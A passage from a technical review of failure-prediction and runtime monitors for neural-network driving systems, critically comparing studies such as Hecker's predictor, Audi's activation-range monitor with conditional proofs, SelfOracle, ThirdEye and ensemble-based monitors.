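| 8 | 2 s | 8° | 0.9 km/h | no | hazardous |
| 9 | 2.25 s | 12° | 1.1 km/h | yes | hazardous |
| 10 | 2.5 s | 6° | 0.8 km/h | no | safe |

The window for sample 0 ends at sample 8, just before the failure at sample 9, so sample 0 is labelled safe. Samples 1 to 9 are labelled hazardous because their windows all include the failure. With the middle thresholds, sample 8 would also count as a failure, which would make sample 0 hazardous. With the strictest thresholds, sample 10 would count as a failure too.

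One failed sample therefore makes nine moments hazardous. If 2% of samples were failures and they lay far apart, 18% of moments would be labelled hazardous. The label also doesn't distinguish a failure two seconds away from one already under way. A predictor that reacted only at sample 9 would classify that moment correctly but would be useless as a warning. Hecker and colleagues don't report lead times.

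The label also doesn't distinguish brief errors from lasting ones. Under the strictest thresholds, an extra 5° at the steering wheel counts as a failure whether it lasts a quarter of a second or two seconds. At 50 km/h, in a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase whose front wheels turn 1° for every 15° at the steering wheel, the shorter error shifts the car sideways by about a centimetre and the longer one by more than 80 centimetres.

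### Why the predictor needs its own data

Hecker and colleagues split the sequences into three equal sets of about 50,000. They trained the driving network on the first set. They then ran it on the second, compared its commands with the human driver's to produce labels, and trained the failure predictor on those labels. They tested both on the third set.

The second set is needed because a network usually makes smaller errors on the examples it trained on than on new ones. A network with over 20 million weights can partly memorise 50,000 sequences, including the quirks of particular roads. Suppose the first set contains one stretch of roadworks, and after ten passes through the data the network steers within 2° of the human there. That stretch would be labelled safe, and a predictor trained on that label would learn that the network can handle roadworks, even though its error might be 15°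 at the next site.

Zhang and Cho expected a separate training set to make their monitor more robust to unfamiliar states than the policy. But they included the policy's training examples in that set, and the labels on those examples would tend to understate the policy's errors.

The three-way split leaves the driving network only a third of the recordings to learn from. If engineers later retrain it on all of them, they will need new recordings to label its errors.

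Hecker and colleagues don't say whether they kept each drive entirely within either the training set or the test set. If neighbouring sequences from one drive ended up in both, the predictor trained on near-copies of some test scenes, and the results overstate how well it would do on a new road.

### Handing the worst scenes to the human

Hecker and colleagues ranked the scenes in the third set by predicted likelihood of failure. They handed the top 10%, 25% or some other share to the human and counted the failures left in the rest. The human's recorded commands are correct by definition, so every scene handed over counted as safe. The reduction in failures is therefore the share of failures that the predictor caught.

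They compared this with handing a human the same amount of driving at regular intervals, a baseline that SafeDAgger's tests lacked. A human who drives a quarter of the time on such a schedule removes about a quarter of the failures.

Hecker and colleagues report the results as a percentage "safety gain" over regular handovers, without giving a formula. The figures make sense if the gain compares the failures that remain under each method. If the human drives a share b of the time and the gain is g, the predictor leaves (1 − b)/(1 + g) of the original failures. The table gives the reported gains and, in brackets, the reduction in failures that this formula implies.

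| Human driving | 5° and 2 km/h | 7° and 3 km/h | 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% (16% fewer) | +23.1% (27% fewer) | +52.5% (41% fewer) |
| 25% | +19.0% (37% fewer) | +64.7% (54% fewer) | +153.7% (70% fewer) |
| 40% | +34.9% (56% fewer) | +116.2% (72% fewer) | +349.9% (87% fewer) |

With the loosest definition of failure, handing over a quarter of the driving removed about 70% of failures, compared with 25% for regular handovers. The predictor was clearly identifying scenes in which the network's driving would differ from the human's.

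The gains are much smaller under the strict definition. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded steering and speed matters more when the thresholds are tight. Another likely reason is that strict thresholds make failures more common. If half of all scenes are hazardous, even a perfect predictor can remove only a fifth of the failures by handing over a tenth of the driving. The implied reductions mean that at most 24% of scenes are hazardous under the loosest thresholds and at most 63% under the strictest. We therefore can't tell from the columns under which definition the predictor ranked scenes best.

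They also don't establish how many alarms would be false. Suppose 10 in every 100 scenes were hazardous under the loosest definition. Handing over 25 scenes would catch 7 of the 10, and the other 18 handovers would be needless. The false-positive rate would be 20%, and 28% of alarms would be correct.

The predictor also beat dropout, a method that needs no failure labels. Dropout runs the driving network several times with different units randomly switched off and treats a wide spread in the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. It uses the driving network itself, which the separate predictor apparently does not. But only the predictor had trained on 50,000 examples labelled with that network's failures, so the comparison doesn't show that looking inside the network is less useful.

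A car on the road couldn't apply the test's procedure directly, because ranking scenes requires having all of them. It would have to compare each score with a threshold fixed in advance, and on a difficult route it might hand over far more than a quarter of the driving. The flagged scenes could also come in many short bursts, and the results don't include the number of separate handovers.

### When the human's driving is the standard

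The driving network failed most noticeably at intersections. Hecker and colleagues attribute much of this to its lack of a route to follow. If the human turned right and the network continued straight on, the label was hazardous, even if both ways were clear. The label can also be hazardous when one driver brakes early for a red light and another brakes late but comfortably. A predictor trained on such labels will raise alarms at ordinary junctions. It may also flag real difficulties, since the network did badly in sharp corners, congested traffic and streets full of pedestrians. The results don't separate the two kinds of alarm, and the reported reductions are not reductions in crashes.

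Guo and colleagues object that labels like these depend heavily on the driving model and explain little about what makes a scene dangerous. The dependence on the model matters less for a monitor that watches only one network. The lack of explanation is a practical problem for the person taking over. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell why their system flagged a scene, and they propose adding short explanations such as "road getting too narrow".

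Other researchers also try to predict failures in advance but define failure differently. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for signs of future hard failures. Kuhn used disengagements, in which a safety driver or the car's safety system ended automated driving. From six months of BMW test drives near Munich, Kuhn took the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of uneventful stretches. The classifiers used camera images, planned paths and the car's motion, but not activations. Together they predicted more than 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15%. *Introspective failure prediction for autonomous driving*, a journal article on 14 hours of BMW driving, reports a false-positive rate of 20%.

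These labels reflect a judgement that the car needed help, though not every disengagement would have led to a crash. Half of the test data were failures, but if only 1% of moments came before a disengagement, the thesis's figures imply that about one alarm in 18 would be correct. Some of the accuracy may come from recognising slow traffic. Kuhn found that the motion-based classifier tended to miss disengagements at higher speeds and to raise false alarms when the car was driving slowly without trouble.

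Hecker and colleagues didn't test a handover, since a human drove throughout the recordings. Kuhn cites evidence that drivers can take up to half a minute to regain control, so a two-second warning may be far too short.

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used recordings of real takeovers to try to predict when drivers of ordinary cars would take back control from driver-assistance systems. With the driver's pedal and steering inputs available, their best model reached an average precision of 0.51, against 0.12 for guessing. When they hid those inputs and cut off the data at least a second before the driver acted, the best score fell to 0.07, against 0.035 for guessing. Most of the apparent predictive ability had therefore come from data that showed the driver starting to take over.

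Hecker's predictor may have had a similar advantage. Its inputs include recent speeds and steering angles, which come from the human driver on a recorded drive. As the human starts to slow down and turn at a junction, the predictor can detect the manoeuvre and learn that the driving network's output is likely to differ from the human's. In a car that the network is driving, the same inputs would reflect the network's own commands, so the predictor would lose that clue. Hecker and colleagues don't report a test with camera images alone, which would have shown how much the predictor relied on the clue.

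## Audi's waypoint network: activation ranges and a conditional proof

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that turns camera images into the next waypoint and the direction the car should face. The network served as a hot standby, a second system that keeps running in case the main one fails. They wanted to prove that a network could never produce a particular bad output in a particular kind of scene, whereas SafeDAgger's classifier and the Swiss failure predictor estimate how likely a driving network is to go wrong. The proof applies only while the network's activations stay within the ranges seen in training, so the car needs a monitor to check that they do.

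### Two attachments near the output

One goal was to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. But no one can write "the road bends right" as a set of conditions on pixel values, and a network of this kind can have millions of neurons, far too many for an exact solver. Running the solver on all possible images doesn't help either, because it always finds a counterexample that looks nothing like a road, which experts dismiss.

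Cheng and colleagues got round both problems by starting from a layer close to the output. They attached a small neural network to this layer and trained it to tell from the activations whether the road bends right. This property classifier had to be right on every training image. They also recorded the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the layer reached on the training images. While the car drives, a monitor raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues add a small margin δ, so the range for neuron i runs from mᵢ to Mᵢ:

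mᵢ = lowest training value − δ, and Mᵢ = highest training value + δ.

The check takes two comparisons per neuron, and building it requires no examples of failure. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling independently proposed the same kind of monitor for image classifiers in *Outside the Box* (2019).

The property classifier and the network's remaining layers take the same layer's activations as input, so the solver can skip everything between the camera and that layer. It searches for any set of activations within the recorded ranges that makes the classifier output "bends right" and the remaining layers steer far left. If none exists, no image can produce that combination without setting off the monitor. The search can be exact because each rectified linear unit in these layers is either off or on, and the rest of the computation is linear. But 20 such units have about a million combinations of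 states, so it helps to start close to the output, where fewer units remain.

### A proof with two neurons

In an invented example, the monitored layer has two neurons, a and b, and the steering command is a − b, where negative values steer left. On the training images, a ranged from 0 to 0.8 and b from 0 to 0.6. The classifier outputs "bends right" when a is at least 0.3. A command of −0.5 or less counts as far left, and anything from −0.1 to 0.1 counts as straight.

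| a | b | Classifier output | Steering | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | bends right | −0.3 | no alarm |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | bends right | 0 (straight) | no alarm |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | bends right | −0.6 (far left) | alarm |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | doesn't bend right | −0.5 (far left) | no alarm |

The first row gives the furthest left that the network can steer while the classifier outputs "bends right" and both neurons stay in range. That value, −0.3, isn't far left, so the property holds. The third row would violate the property, but its b is above 0.6, so the monitor raises an alarm.

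The second row is a counterexample to a stronger property, that the network never steers straight when the road bends right. It consists of two activation values that perhaps no road scene produces together. The ranges treat each neuron separately, so they allow combinations that never occurred in training. Cheng and colleagues found that ranges alone were often too loose for a useful proof. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the limit on their difference excludes 81% of the combinations that the ranges allow.

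### When the classifier is wrong

Some networks don't need a property classifier. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a network that chooses which car to follow from a list of up to ten detected vehicles. To prove that it never chooses an empty place in the list, engineers can directly state the condition that places nine and ten are empty. For a network that takes camera images, the condition depends on a trained classifier, which can make mistakes.

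If the classifier outputs "bends right" on a straight road, the proof covers a frame that it didn't need to, but if the classifier misses a right bend, the proof doesn't cover that frame. The last row of the table shows a dangerous case, in which the car steers far left, perhaps on a road that bends right, and the monitor raises no alarm because both neurons are in range.

The error term γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on the images used to train the classifier. If 10% of frames show right bends and the classifier misses 5% of those, then γ is 0.005 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%.

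The 99.5% figure can mislead because it consists mostly of frames to which the property doesn't apply. On right bends, the proof covers only 95% of frames. If right bends made up 1% of frames and the classifier missed all of them, the guarantee would still hold with 99% probability, although the proof would cover no right bends. A more useful figure is γ divided by the share of frames that show right bends. The paper gives no value of γ for the Audi network. Estimating it would take labelled images from outside the training set, because the classifier is perfect on the training set by design.

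### What the solver proved

The training images came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varied weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network can't suggest steering far left when the road bends right, provided that the activations stay in range and the classifier is right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight when the road bends right, and they suspect that this is mainly due to a limitation of the network.

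The unproved property matters more in practice. A network would have to be badly broken to turn sharply the wrong way on a motorway, but it could plausibly respond too weakly to a bend. At 100 km/h, a car that drives straight for two seconds on a bend with a 500-metre radius ends up about 3 metres off its path, which is most of a lane's width.

The usefulness of the ranges depends on what the training images cover. The *nn-dependability-kit* paper sorts motorway images by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface, which gives 72 combinations. Its six sample photographs from the A9 cover six of them. A range monitor does not record these combinations. One training frame with strong glare can widen a neuron's range for every condition, and the monitor will then accept equally extreme values at night or in rain.

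Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the Audi monitor raised an alarm or what the car should do when it did. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) studied what engineers can do after an alarm. They used a one-tenth-scale car whose network placed a waypoint on the camera image, and recorded activation ranges just after the convolutional layers. When an image pushed a neuron out of range on the track, they widened the range to include the new value and ran the solver again. Because they reused parts of the old proof, this took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time. Fine-tuning the network also invalidates the proof, and re-proving the property took 4% to 38% of the original time.

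The property still held in all these cases. But once engineers widen a range, the monitor stops raising alarms for similar scenes. The new proof covers only that property, so the network may still handle those scenes badly in other ways.

### Patterns of active neurons

A range monitor can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, had already tried a method that can. They record only whether each neuron in a late layer is on (above zero) or off, so a layer of five neurons might produce the pattern 10110. For each class, they store the patterns of all the training images that the network correctly assigned to it. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern is too far from every stored pattern for the predicted class.

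The monitor uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are two apart. Allowing a larger distance makes the monitor more tolerant. The method ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so it would treat values of 0.1 and 50 alike, while a range monitor would probably flag the 50.

They tested it on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on one that recognises German traffic signs, where they monitored only the stop-sign class. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and those for stop signs are consistent with a total of 240 images. A false alarm here is an alarm on an image the network classified correctly.

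| Test | Distance allowed | Alarms | On misclassified images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (10,000 images) | 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 |
| Digits | 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 |
| Digits | 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Stop signs (240 images) | 0 | 79 | 8 | 71 |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 | 7 | 29 |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The paper emphasises the share of alarms that were correct, which rose to 32% for digits and 55% for stop signs. With no differences allowed, the monitor flagged 69% of the 119 images that the digit network misclassified, but with up to two allowed it flagged only 16%. The stop-sign results look better, since correct alarms fell only from eight to six while false alarms fell from 71 to five, but the 55% is based on just 11 alarms.

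The paper also describes a trial on a motorway system that selects the car ahead, but gives no figures for it. The pattern method also takes more memory and time than storing ranges. When Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a layer of 84 neurons, their laptop ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory. The traffic-sign test had avoided this problem by monitoring only a quarter of its 84 neurons, chosen for their influence on the output. On the digits, checking 10,000 images took 17 seconds with patterns from one layer and 2 seconds with ranges from four.

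### Allowing for small changes

Both kinds of monitor can raise an alarm because the light differs slightly from that in the training images. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this on a laboratory race track and considered a 1% false-positive rate too high for driving.

Cheng's solution builds the monitor from intervals. For each training image, an algorithm lets every pixel change by up to Δ and calculates an interval for each monitored neuron that contains its value under any such change. A range monitor records this interval instead of the neuron's actual value. In a pattern monitor, if a neuron might be either on or off under such changes, both states count as a match. Engineers can also apply Δ to the values in an early layer instead of the pixels.

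This guarantees that the monitor never raises an alarm on an image if every pixel is within Δ of the corresponding pixel in some training image. On the race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images, the false-positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. Assuming ten frames a second, false alarms would drop from about four a minute to fewer than one. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but does not give the rates. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but also hardly ever raised an alarm in the unfamiliar scenes.

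The guarantee can prevent a needed alarm. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the background by less than Δ at every pixel. If the training set contains the same view without the pedestrian, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm. Wider ranges also make the safety property harder to prove. In the two-neuron example, raising the upper limit of b from 0.6 to 0.8 would allow a steering command of −0.5 on a right bend, so the proof would fail.

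### What an alarm guarantees, and what silence does

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka describe the pattern monitor as giving a "sure guarantee", whereas a trained detector gives probabilities. When the monitor raises an alarm, it is certain that no stored pattern lies within the allowed distance, but the network may still be right. Even at the most tolerant setting for the digits, 41 of the 60 alarms were on images that the network had classified correctly.

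The absence of an alarm guarantees less. Henzinger and colleagues point out that activations inside the ranges may still come from an unfamiliar kind of input, because the ranges also contain points that no training image produced. With the Audi proof, the absence of an alarm rules out one specific error, as long as the classifier is right, but not others, such as a waypoint that is slightly too far left on every frame.

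The proof also covers only one frame at a time. It doesn't establish that a series of permitted waypoints keeps the car in its lane, because that depends on the car's speed, its controller and the road. Cheng and colleagues did not test the monitor in closed loop, so there is no evidence of how a car would behave when an alarm disables the waypoint network.

### What late layers discard

Cheng and colleagues also tried to train property classifiers for traffic in adjacent lanes. The classifiers' accuracy was close to chance, so the team could not prove anything about such traffic. Proving a property such as "never move left when there is a car on the left" requires a classifier that can detect that car.

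The likely reason is that the network's output doesn't depend on that traffic. Suppose two images show the same bend and have the same correct waypoint, but only one has a lorry in the next lane. Training then doesn't push the network to keep information about the lorry, and layers that reduce a large image to a few numbers tend to lose information that doesn't affect the output. Once it is lost, a classifier or monitor that reads only the late layers can't recover it.

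A failed classifier doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a larger one might still find it. But other experiments support the explanation. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), researchers trained networks on ten classes of images, then tested how well linear probes on each layer could recognise ten other classes. The probes got worse in the later layers, where the activations varied in fewer independent ways. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) states the hypothesis that early layers extract useful features and later layers compress them.

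This suggests that monitors should read earlier layers, where they may be better at detecting missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained monitors to detect when a lidar-based network had missed a road user in the corridor ahead of the car. The monitors used simple statistics of the activations over four successive frames.

| Layers read | AUROC | False-positive rate when catching 95% of failures |
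|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.661 | 83.8% |
| Middle | 0.694 | 80.5% |
| Late | 0.637 | 89.8% |
| Early and middle | 0.704 | 75.9% |
| All three | 0.692 | 82.7% |

Adding the late layer to the other two made the monitor worse. Even the best combination was weak. Failures made up about 15% of the test frames, so at the setting that caught 95% of the failures, only about 18% of alarms would have been correct.

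Monitoring earlier layers helps detect only some kinds of unfamiliar input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) extended the range monitor to several layers and replaced its yes-or-no answer with a count of out-of-range values. For a network trained on 100 classes of small photographs, adding earlier layers raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.90 for very different images, such as handwritten digits and textures, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.77 for unfamiliar objects in similar photographs. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which hardly distinguish one ordinary photograph from another. In a driving network, they might reveal fog or a dirty lens more readily than an unusual vehicle on a clear day.

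The proof, however, is easier from a late layer, because starting from an earlier one would leave the solver with more neurons and layers to search. Engineers could keep the ranges for the proof in a late layer and add a separate monitor on an earlier one. When Henzinger and colleagues monitored several late layers of the digit network and raised an alarm if any layer's activations were out of range, most of the extra alarms were correct.

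Audi's engineers could also make the network retain more information by retraining it to output the positions of nearby cars too, as Zhang and Cho did. They would then have to record new activation ranges and prove the property again.

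## Udacity simulator studies: monitors trained without failures

The range monitor for Audi's waypoint network needed no examples of failure, but nobody reported what it did before a crash. Andrea Stocco, Paolo Tonella and several co-authors have tested related monitors on simulated cars that do crash. Each monitor scores every frame and raises an alarm when the score is unusually high compared with scores from normal driving. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first monitor, SelfOracle, which uses only the camera image. Its successors also use the driving network.

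The team counts a failure only when the car hits something or leaves the road. Zhang and Cho, and Hecker and colleagues, used steering error instead. The SelfOracle paper rejects that measure because the best steering angle in a new scene is generally unknown and depends on the car's speed. The team trains the monitors without any failures and uses the recorded ones only for testing.

### SelfOracle: how badly can a network redraw the road?

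SelfOracle relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on normal driving rebuilds such images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt ones x′:

e = (1/N) Σ (x − x′)², where N is the number of pixel values in the image.

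A single odd frame rarely affects the driving, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with a threshold.

To set the threshold, engineers collect the reconstruction errors from normal driving and fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for quantities that are always positive. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and place the threshold so that a share ε of the curve lies above it. For one autoencoder, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. The monitor then raises an alarm when the error exceeds about 0.056 (1.5 times the average) for an ε of 5%, or about 0.065 (1.7 times the average) for an ε of 1%.

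SelfOracle has no access to the driving network. Their only connection is that both were trained on the same kind of images. The method assumes that if its autoencoder can't rebuild an image, the driving network can't handle that image either.

### Seventy-two drives in bad weather

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator, where cars follow closed tracks at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). They trained three steering networks, including DAVE-2, until each could drive several laps in normal conditions without failing. Each network then drove two laps of each of three tracks under eight conditions: normal weather, a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-and-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The rain, snow and fog grew heavier and then lighter over a minute, so the car met the same stretch of road in different conditions.

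The recorded drives were divided into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a detection only if it fell in a window that ended 50 frames before the failure. At 10 to 12 frames a second, that gave roughly four to eight seconds of warning. The best-known version of SelfOracle uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the numbers it compresses each input into. Its results cover 526 failures.

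| False-alarm setting | Failures detected | False-positive rate, normal weather | False-positive rate, altered weather | Alarms in altered weather that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% for the setting that caught 77% of failures, but the results table gives 4.6%, which is nearly one false alarm a minute in the weather best covered by the monitor's training. The rates also exclude repeated false alarms soon after the first, on the grounds that the car would already be responding.

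For comparison, the team rebuilt the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier tool. The check measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. At the 5% setting, it detected 33% of the failures, with a false-positive rate of 9.7% in altered weather.

According to the abstract, SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead. Performance fell only slightly when the team required earlier warnings, but they advise caution about this result. The weather worsened gradually by design, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road, which would not be the case with a sudden hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

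### Two ways of using the driving network

A monitor that receives only images can't detect a fault in the driving network. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with attention maps, which show how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. ThirdEye computes these maps from the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the pixels. They are unrelated to the attention layers in transformers. Because such gradients fluctuate sharply, ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps.

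The map consists of gradients rather than activations, but in a network of rectified linear units the gradient depends on which units are on. The map therefore reflects the same on-off patterns that some of the activation monitors record, but only through their effect on steering.

ThirdEye reduces each map to a single score, which is either the map's average value, the change from one frame to the next, or the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. It then sets a threshold with a gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does. The published formula for the change between frames averages the signed differences over all pixels, which is the same as subtracting one map's average from the other's. If the bright areas moved from the lane markings to the trees but the total brightness stayed the same, that score would be zero. The software may use absolute values,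 since the gamma distribution requires positive scores.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) instead used the spread of several steering outputs. Monte Carlo dropout, like the dropout method Hecker and colleagues tried, gets this spread by running one network repeatedly. A deep ensemble gets it from several networks that share a design and training data but start from different random weights.

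Suppose five networks in an ensemble steer 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1° and 2.2° on a sunny road. The variance of these angles is 0.02. In heavy snow the same networks might steer −5°, −4°, 1°, 2° and 6°, with a variance of 16.4, which would set off an alarm. But if all five missed a bend and steered straight ahead, the variance would be zero and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Networks trained on the same data can easily share such a mistake.

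None of these monitors takes activations as input, although dropout and attention maps need access to the network's inner layers. The table compares the three studies, but the detection rates in its last row come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors.

| | SelfOracle (2019) | ThirdEye (2022) | Dropout and ensembles (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score uses | Camera image | Gradient of steering with respect to pixels | Spread of steering outputs |
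| Simulator | Udacity | Udacity | Udacity |
| Networks that drove | DAVE-2 and two others | DAVE-2 and 20 faulty versions | Recordings from the ThirdEye study |
| Failures tested | 526 | 349 | 265 |
| Warning window | About 4 to 8 s before failure | One-second windows, up to 3 s before | Same, corrected for frame rate |
| False-alarm setting | 5% or 1% | 5% | Best of five, from 5% to 0.001% |
| Failures detected | 77% or 56% | 99% with the frame-to-frame score | 92% with dropout, 94% with five networks |

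### The same drives, a different winner

The two later studies share three sets of drives. The first contains extreme weather and darkness from the SelfOracle tests, and the second contains milder rain, fog and snow. The third has sunny weather but faulty driving networks, which the researchers deliberately trained with errors such as wrong labels or a poor learning rate. These networks caused 66% of the 349 failures in the ThirdEye study.

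Grewal and colleagues ran all the monitors on these drives using the same protocol. The table shows the share of failures each monitor detected, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | False-alarm setting | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks | All | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 1% | 96% | 83% | 95% | 92% | 37% |
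| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 100% | 89% | 92% | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 100% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 95% | 84% | 57% | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 94% | 75% | 95% | 88% | 24% |

The ensembles did best, and a small one runs quickly. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 13.6 for dropout. ThirdEye was about 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that figure refers to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye needed about a quarter of a second per image, which is too slow for a camera taking ten pictures a second.

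The false-alarm settings differ because Grewal and colleagues report each monitor at the setting that gave it the best results on these same failures. An engineer would have to choose the setting before seeing any failures and might choose a worse one.

The ranking of the two older monitors also changed. Both studies combine detection and precision in a measure called F₃, which gives more weight to detection:

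F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R), where P is the share of alarms that were correct and R is the share of failures detected.

In 2022, ThirdEye's best average F₃ was 85% and SelfOracle's was 57%. In 2024, ThirdEye scored 66% and SelfOracle 75%. The later study tested SelfOracle at a stricter setting and measured each recording's frame rate, whereas the earlier one assumed 15 frames in every window. SelfOracle's 2022 score also looks too low. In extreme weather, its precision of 23% and detection rate of 87% would give an F₃ of about 68%, but the published figure is 33%. Averaging over different kinds of weather might explain part of the gap. Because the ranking depends so much on the details of the test, it is weak evidence that attention maps work better or worse than camera images.

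The results for faulty networks are less impressive than they look. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues set ThirdEye's threshold using a healthy network on sunny laps, then applied it to the faulty networks' attention maps. If those maps always looked different from a healthy network's, ThirdEye would raise alarms throughout the drive and catch every failure without predicting any of them. The team suggests that the faulty networks are uncertain all the time, which would explain why requiring earlier warnings didn't reduce detection. But in the one example they plot, the score rises sharply a few seconds before the car misses a bend.

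The ensembles have a different problem, which is that they don't include the network that is steering. Their members were all healthy networks that could drive several laps in sunny weather without failing, and they apparently scored images recorded while a faulty network drove. Disagreement among the members can show that the car has reached an awkward position, but not what is going wrong inside the faulty network.

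### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

An autoencoder's novelty score may be high in light snow that leaves the lane markings perfectly visible, and low on an ordinary-looking sunny bend that the network can't steer through. The Udacity tests contain many of these false alarms and missed failures.

At SelfOracle's 5% setting, 1,027 of the 1,432 alarms in altered weather were not followed by a failure within the test window. Many of those scenes really were unusual, so the autoencoder had identified them correctly, but the alarms were still unnecessary. In the 2024 study, SelfOracle detected 82% of the faulty networks' failures in sunny weather one second ahead, but only 41% three seconds ahead. This is probably because the image starts to look strange only once the car is leaving its usual path. In the missed bend example, SelfOracle reacted after the car had left the road.

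The two later studies hardly test the first kind of mistake. Both report counting false alarms on sunny laps with a healthy network, although they also describe precision as measured in abnormal conditions. If only the sunny laps counted, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever it snowed, and none of those alarms would count as false, even when the car drove safely.

Researchers who study image classifiers have objected more generally to treating the detection of unfamiliar data as a substitute for the detection of errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) calls it a surrogate task, and says that a monitor meant to catch a classifier's errors should be scored on those errors. For example, a network that has learned to tell apes from bears may still correctly recognise a breed of ape missing from its training data. *Out-Of-Distribution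 Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports experiments in which the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best detector of errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for novelty generally did worse at detecting failures.

A monitor can instead be trained on the driving network's errors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) did this with maps similar to ThirdEye's. A second network learned to predict the size of PilotNet's steering error, and its predictions were better from the maps than from camera images.

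Stocco, Calzana and colleagues reply that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown during training, and that if engineers had examples, they would use them to train a better driving network. The public Udacity driving recordings also contained no crashes. A monitor trained on the few available failures might recognise only those.

The first part of this reply is too strong. A network can keep failing on the same bends no matter how often it sees them, and a monitor could learn where those bends are. Simulators can also produce many crashes. The risk of missing a new kind of failure is harder to dismiss.

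### Recent tests of the two approaches

Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested whether unusual moments are closer to danger than random ones. They took simulated city drives that had ended safely, chose up to four moments from each, and replayed ten seconds around each moment with small changes to a nearby vehicle. They counted the resulting collisions for two driving networks, InterFuser and TransFuser.

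| How the moments were chosen | Collisions, InterFuser | Collisions, TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| Highest SelfOracle error | 65 | 23 |
| Forecast from positions and speeds | 94 | 28 |

SelfOracle's score roughly doubled the number of collisions found for one network and made almost no difference for the other. A simple calculation of where the vehicles were heading worked better for both. Both scores were used to find test cases, so the results don't show how either would perform as a live alarm.

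Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared a monitor trained on failures with one trained only on safe driving. They ran Baidu's Apollo, a modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Both monitors read the messages its modules exchange, such as detected vehicles and planned paths. The first learned to predict a collision within three seconds. The second was an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle and trained on frames without collisions. The results below use thresholds chosen to give a 5% false-positive rate on separate validation drives.

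| Scenario | Monitor | Unsafe frames detected | Alarms that were correct | AUROC | Average precision (guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars cutting in on a highway | Autoencoder | 11% | 6% | 0.58 | 0.05 (0.04) |
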